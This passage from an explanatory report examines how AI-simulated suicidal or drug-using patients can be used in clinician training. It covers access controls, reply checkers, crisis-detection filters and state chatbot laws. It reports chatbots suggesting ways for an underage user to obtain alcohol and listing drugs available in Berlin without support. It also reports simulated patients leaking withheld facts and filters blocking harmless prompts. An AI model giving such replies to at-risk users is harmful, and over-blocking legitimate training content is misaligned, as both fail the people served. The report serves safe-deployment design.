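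Judging harm by who is using a model and why works badly for the people most at risk, because a suicidal person may seek out exactly the text that would harm them. It also requires the provider to find out who each user is and what they want the text for. Stapleton and colleagues protected their prototypes with only a shared username and password, which can't establish either. They also didn't test whether anyone learned from their simulated patient, so the benefit they argued for was still unproven in 2023.

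Their proposal for separate licences partly answers the first objection, since a provider can check a university more easily than an anonymous user. It leaves open how suicidal people outside institutions would get access, although their exclusion was one of the paper's main complaints. A provider could admit them through patient groups or paid design work, but someone would still have to decide who is well enough to take part, and Stapleton and colleagues would probably find that decision patronising.

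### Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and drug use

The argument for looser filters is stronger for some subjects than for others, because what a simulated patient needs to reveal and what a reader could misuse both depend on the subject.

| Subject | What the patient has to convey | What could be hazardous to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | How often they come, whether there is a plan, and how strong the intent is | Instructions, comparisons of methods, and praise of dying |
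| Self-harm | What sets it off, what it does for the patient, and whether it is getting worse | Techniques and ways of hiding injuries |
| Drug use | What the patient takes, how much, how often and with what consequences | How to obtain, prepare or combine drugs |

Stapleton and colleagues' argument is strongest for suicidal thoughts. Nearly everything a trainee has to find out concerns feelings, intentions and history, which nobody can follow as instructions, so the simulator's author can leave out the hazardous details and lose almost nothing. The remaining risk is the emotional effect on a vulnerable reader, which depends mostly on who has access to the simulator.

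With self-harm, leaving out the technique removes less of the danger. Many people hurt themselves because it brings relief, and a counsellor has to understand this to suggest anything that might replace it. A simulated patient who explains the relief honestly is therefore useful for training, but the same explanation could appeal to a teenager who is already tempted. Who can use the simulator therefore matters even when the patient describes no injury, and it matters more if the simulated patients are the same age as the people at risk.

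Useful and hazardous details overlap most when the subject is drug use. A nurse assessing overdose risk needs to know how much a patient takes and what else they take with it, so a rule against mentioning amounts would spoil the interview. The simulated patient can report an amount as part of its history, preferably one the case author has checked, without recommending it or explaining how to prepare the drug.

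Models may also be less guarded about alcohol and drugs than about suicide. In Rolvien and colleagues' study, all the worst ratings went to conversations about alcohol. When a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, the animated therapist suggested having the user's parents or 18-year-old sister buy it. A request for help with research on addiction produced a list of drugs available in Berlin, with no warning or offer of support. An operator who tests a simulator only with suicidal patients would miss failures like these.

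## How can a simulator be open for training and closed to misuse?

A global filter treats a nursing student interviewing Martin the same as a suicidal stranger who has come across him. An operator can replace it with narrower controls over who may interview Martin, what he may say and what happens if the trainee is upset. Each of these controls will sometimes fail, so the operator needs several.

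### Who can reach the patient

A university can require students to log in with their own accounts, show Martin only to those on the course, and remove him when the module ends. Students can give anyone a shared password, like the one that protected Stapleton and colleagues' prototypes. With personal accounts, the university can also see whom to contact if a student seems to be at risk. But these accounts do not keep out every suicidal user, because some students are suicidal.

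Only teachers should be able to write or edit patients, so that a suicidal student cannot create a patient modelled on themselves.

Once access is restricted, the operator can ask the provider to loosen the filters on Martin's replies in this deployment only. A public counselling chatbot run by the same hospital would keep the default settings.

### CARE's safeguards in a doctoral course

*Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clinical psychology programme in California used CARE with 29 first-year students. This seems to be the course in which students met Katrina, the patient who joked about her suicidal thoughts. Over ten weeks, students could talk to 12 patients voiced by GPT-4o. Some were suicidal or injured themselves, and others behaved in sexually inappropriate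 ways towards the therapist.

Two people reviewed each patient before students met it. The teaching assistant, who had clinical training and had taken the course, revised the rules for the patient's behaviour. The instructor, a licensed clinical psychologist, then confirmed that the patient was clinically appropriate and suited the week's learning objectives. Nine patients came from transcripts the course already used and three from published cases, so the model presumably had less to invent.

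Students met the suicidal patients in the week they studied suicide risk, so they could discuss those patients in class. Converse and colleagues report no content warnings, although the syllabus gave students some advance notice.

CARE was compulsory at first, but the instructors made it optional in the second week after students raised concerns. Students who declined could do extra exercises on Skillsetter, a platform on which trainees record a reply to a short video of an actor. Four of the 29 students never used CARE. Skillsetter covered the same weekly topics, so opting out of CARE did not let students avoid the subject of suicide. A student recently bereaved by suicide might need an alternative to both.

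Students could also keep their data out of the research without the instructor knowing. If something upset them, they could speak to the instructor or teaching assistant, or use the programme's existing support services.

Additional models screened the patients' replies for inappropriate content, but nobody read the conversations as they happened and no software checked for distressed students. No student reported a harmful reply, but Converse and colleagues cannot rule one out because they did not review the sessions systematically. For courses that are larger or not taught by a clinician, they recommend regular transcript review, automatic flagging or check-ins after each session.

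The course shows that such safeguards are practical, since the teaching assistant spent one or two hours a week on written feedback and review. It does not show that the safeguards prevented harm, because the study measured students' opinions of CARE rather than their distress. These students were also closely supervised, whereas a crisis-line volunteer practising at home might have nobody to talk to afterwards.

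### What the patient may say

Martin should be able to describe his suicidal thoughts and say how strongly he intends to act on them and whether he has a plan. He can mention in general terms that he has considered a method. He should not give instructions, name quantities or compare methods. When the model plays a patient who uses drugs, it should give no amounts except those the case author wrote into the history.

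Writing these limits into the persona is not enough. In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play five patients with physical illnesses and told it to withhold four or five facts about each, such as the diagnosis, unless the interviewer drew them out appropriately. In 100 interviews of ten ordinary questions each, the patients never refused to answer or left the role, but they revealed a forbidden fact about 0.6 times per interview. The model was small and the withheld facts were harmless, but a simulated patient that reveals a diagnosis too early might also reveal a detail about a suicide method.

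An operator can have a second model check each reply before the trainee sees it. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) tested such a check on simulated patients with cognitive impairment, who sometimes say offensive things. The check caught every harmful reply from the more severely impaired patients.

A strict check can also block harmless replies. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built such a check for mental health chatbots, with four rules set by two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. A language model answers factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the reply gives a dose, and a program applies the rules to the answers. This lets a reviewer trace each block to a specific rule.

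Two of the rules would suit Martin. One lets a reply name a medicine but not give a dose or instructions for taking it. The other, for conversations about self-harm or eating disorders, forbids numerical targets and approval of the behaviour but always allows sympathy for the emotion. A third rule requires a crisis line in any reply to a user in crisis or in a conversation about self-harm, which would make Martin break character constantly. An operator therefore has to choose rules for a simulated patient separately from rules for a helper.

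After Lyu and colleagues revised their system, it blocked replies to 16% of 500 borderline but harmless prompts, up from 6%. The clinicians' changes to the rules accounted for six of the 50 extra blocks, and rewording the questions put to the language model accounted for the rest. A school should therefore repeat its test interviews after any change to the check, even to its wording.

If the check stops one of Martin's replies, the program could substitute a line in his voice, such as "I'd rather not go into how." The interview could then continue, and the log should record that the check, not Martin's author, supplied the line.

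### A way out of the role

Trainees need a way to stop Martin that does not depend on the model detecting their distress. A stop button can do this if the program, rather than the model, responds by ending the interview, removing the persona and showing a crisis line and the name of someone on duty. Typing an agreed phrase should do the same. Stopping should not affect a trainee's mark, or trainees may carry on when they shouldn't.

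### Crisis filters and general filters

Software can also look for trainees who are in distress but do not press the button. It should score only the trainee's messages, because Martin is a character in crisis and his answers would trigger an alert in every interview. It may still need to read his answers for context, since a reply like "Me too" is unclear without the message before it.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter built for this kind of task with two general ones, from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The specialised filter, made by the health technology company Verily, screens for suicide risk, self-harm, substance misuse, abuse, psychosis and other crises.

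The researchers used two sets of messages. Verily's set had 1,800 messages written by language models, and the second had 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from an NVIDIA dataset. Half the messages in each set showed a crisis. Clinicians labelled or checked every message. Sensitivity is the share of crisis messages that a filter flags, and specificity is the share of non-crisis messages that it does not flag.

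| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily set | Specificity, Verily set | Sensitivity, NVIDIA set | Specificity, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's crisis filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's general filter | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's general filter | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

On Verily's messages, the crisis filter missed nine of the 900 crises and OpenAI's missed 523. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the general filters do not cover all the same kinds of crisis. Most of the researchers work for Verily and own shares in it.

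The second set is the better guide to how the filter would perform in a simulator. The harmless messages in Verily's set were about topics such as appointments, insurance and test results, which are easy to distinguish from a crisis. The crisis filter wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages in the second set, which was about suicide and self-harm. In an interview with Martin, nearly everything the trainee writes may concern suicide, so false alarms could be even more common. Nelson and colleagues tested only single messages in English, and none came from real users of a health service.

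### What false alarms mean for trainees

Suppose 1,000 trainees interview Martin and 2% of them are in real distress. A detector judges each trainee once, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These figures are invented, but the specificity is higher than any of the three filters achieved on the NVIDIA messages.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trainees in real distress | 18 | 2 |
| 980 other trainees | 49 | 931 |

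Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27%, are correct. If every alert stopped the interview, the program would wrongly interrupt 49 trainees. Many of them would probably have just summarised Martin's answers, and they might conclude they had said something wrong.

These mistakes do much less harm if a person first checks the flagged message discreetly, in context, and contacts the trainee only if there is reason for concern. At ten minutes each, 67 checks would take about 11 hours, which is manageable across 1,000 trainees. The person who checks the messages should not also grade the trainees, because trainees may hide distress from someone who decides whether they pass. Nelson and colleagues also recommend having a person review alerts.

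A quiet check can delay help, and a student who writes at midnight that they are about to harm themselves cannot wait until the office opens. The program should stop the interview at once when a student plainly says this, even though it will occasionally stop one by mistake. The school could also open the simulator only when someone is on duty.

The calculation is optimistic because it counts one verdict per trainee, while most filters judge each message and a trainee may send 20 in an interview. If each harmless message had a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 64% of the undistressed trainees would be flagged at least once, or about 630 people instead of 49. To keep the figure at 49, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.7% per message. In practice, false alarms would cluster around certain phrases and affect fewer people, but a school should still ask whether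 a product's error rate is per message or per interview.

The detector also misses two distressed trainees, so a teacher should debrief everyone, including those who seemed calm.

Monitoring reduces students' privacy. In the term before they used CARE's simulated patients, students gave privacy as one of their main reasons for not uploading recordings of their role-plays. Later, 12 of 25 worried that their data would help build an AI therapist. A school should tell students who can read their messages, why and for how long. If students speak aloud, it should also check that the transcripts are accurate, because a detector cannot flag words missing from the transcript. Ten of the 25 students reported inaccurate transcripts.

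### Do companion-chatbot laws cover simulated patients?

Several American states now regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. None of the laws below mentions simulated patients, so the interpretations that follow are based on the laws' wording, and an operator would need legal advice.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Martin gives human-like responses, but he fits the rest of the definition poorly if he talks only about his own troubles and forgets the trainee afterwards. A simulated patient who remembers the same trainee for weeks comes closer to the definition.

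The law excludes bots used only for a business's operational purposes or internal research, among other uses. A hospital training its own staff might rely on this exclusion, but a university's position is less clear because education is not among the listed uses. Gluck (2026) warns in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that a definition based on what a system can do may also cover tools such as AI tutors.

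If SB 243 does apply to a simulator, the operator must have a protocol against "the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Read literally, the first requirement covers Martin's answer to the trainee's most important question. The text has no exception for fiction or training, though the legislators were surely thinking of users at risk. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

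New York's law is narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system is an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. Martin does none of these if he keeps no memory and answers questions about himself. The law also defines a user as someone using the companion for personal use, and excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes.

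Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains that New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. The law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm expressed by users and to refer those users to crisis services. It does not restrict what the companion says about itself. A simulator that monitored trainees and offered them a crisis line would therefore meet this duty without restricting what Martin says about himself.

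Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, and California added Adam's Law (SB 1119). The table draws on the statutes, Gluck's comparison, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Law | In force | Exclusions that matter for training | Main duty concerning suicide | Professional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Internal business use; anything other than personal use | Detect users at risk and refer them | Probably outside |
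| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Operational purposes; internal research | Prevent suicidal content reaching users; refer those at risk | Unclear |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Software solely for education | Detect and refer; prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm | Probably outside |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Narrow curriculum tools without open-ended companionship; anything other than personal use | Detect and refer; prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it | Probably outside |
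| California SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Colleges' chatbots for educational settings only; workplace-only chatbots | Crisis protocol for users under 18 | Outside if a college or employer runs it for its own people |

Washington's rule against describing how to self-harm closely matches the limit on what Martin may say. A simulator that kept to that limit would be in a better legal position in Washington even if the law did cover it.

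Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. Its exemption for colleges and workplaces does not cover the crisis duty in SB 243, which remains in force. The exemption may weaken a university's argument that SB 243 does not apply, because legislators would have had little reason to exempt college chatbots if none could count as companion chatbots.

A simulator for teenage peer supporters would face more rules under Adam's Law, including a default limit of one hour per session. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law's text is more flexible. When the threat is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

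### A patient who plays down his suicidal thoughts

Suppose a university uses the version of Martin who at first denies his suicidal thoughts, but admits to them if the trainee notices that he has given away his dog and asks again.

Before the interview, the program tells the trainee that some patients in the module are suicidal, and explains who may read the transcript and how to stop the interview. During the interview, it sends the trainee's messages to both Martin and the detector, and checks Martin's replies before displaying them. The table gives the whole configuration. "Reasoned" means that a control is supported by argument rather than by a test.

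| Control | Risk it addresses | Cost in realism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal student accounts, open during the module | A suicidal stranger meets Martin | None | CARE used student accounts; effect untested |
| Clinicians review the persona, including the hint about the dog | Martin is misleading or harmful | The hint may be neater than a real patient's | CARE used clinical review; effect untested |
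| Filter on Martin's replies blocks only high severity, for this deployment | The filter removes his admission | He may still be cut off if he mentions a method | Reasoned from Microsoft's definitions |
| Second model checks for instructions and quantities | Martin gives usable details about a method | He is vague about his plan, and replies take longer | Tested on other simulated patients, not suicidal ones |
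| Stop button run by the program | Martin answers a trainee who needs help | A visible reminder that this is an exercise | Reasoned |
| Detector on the trainee's messages, with a quiet check by a person | Nobody notices a distressed trainee | Trainees may speak less freely if someone might read their words | Filters tested on single messages, not on trainees |
| Logs that record every block and substituted line | The teacher mistakes a safeguard's effect for Martin's denial | None during the interview | Reasoned |
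| Limit of two interviews before a debriefing | Repeated exposure and false confidence | Less practice with different patients | Reasoned |

Before the class, the teacher should test Martin's denial with two sets of interviews. In the first, a scripted trainee accepts his first answer, and Martin should never admit to suicidal thoughts. In the second, the trainee asks about the dog and then asks again about suicidal thoughts, and Martin should always admit to them. If 60 interviews of each kind produced no failures, the teacher could be 95% confident that each failure rate was below 5%. The first set matters because Harada's patients often revealed what they were supposed to withhold. The second would show whether safety training makes Martin keep denying the thoughts when he should admit to them.

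The warning at the start also has a drawback, because a student who expects a suicidal patient will look for one. The university can reduce this problem by giving the warning once for the whole module and including patients who are depressed but not suicidal. Students would then know that suicide might come up, but would still have to ask each patient about it.
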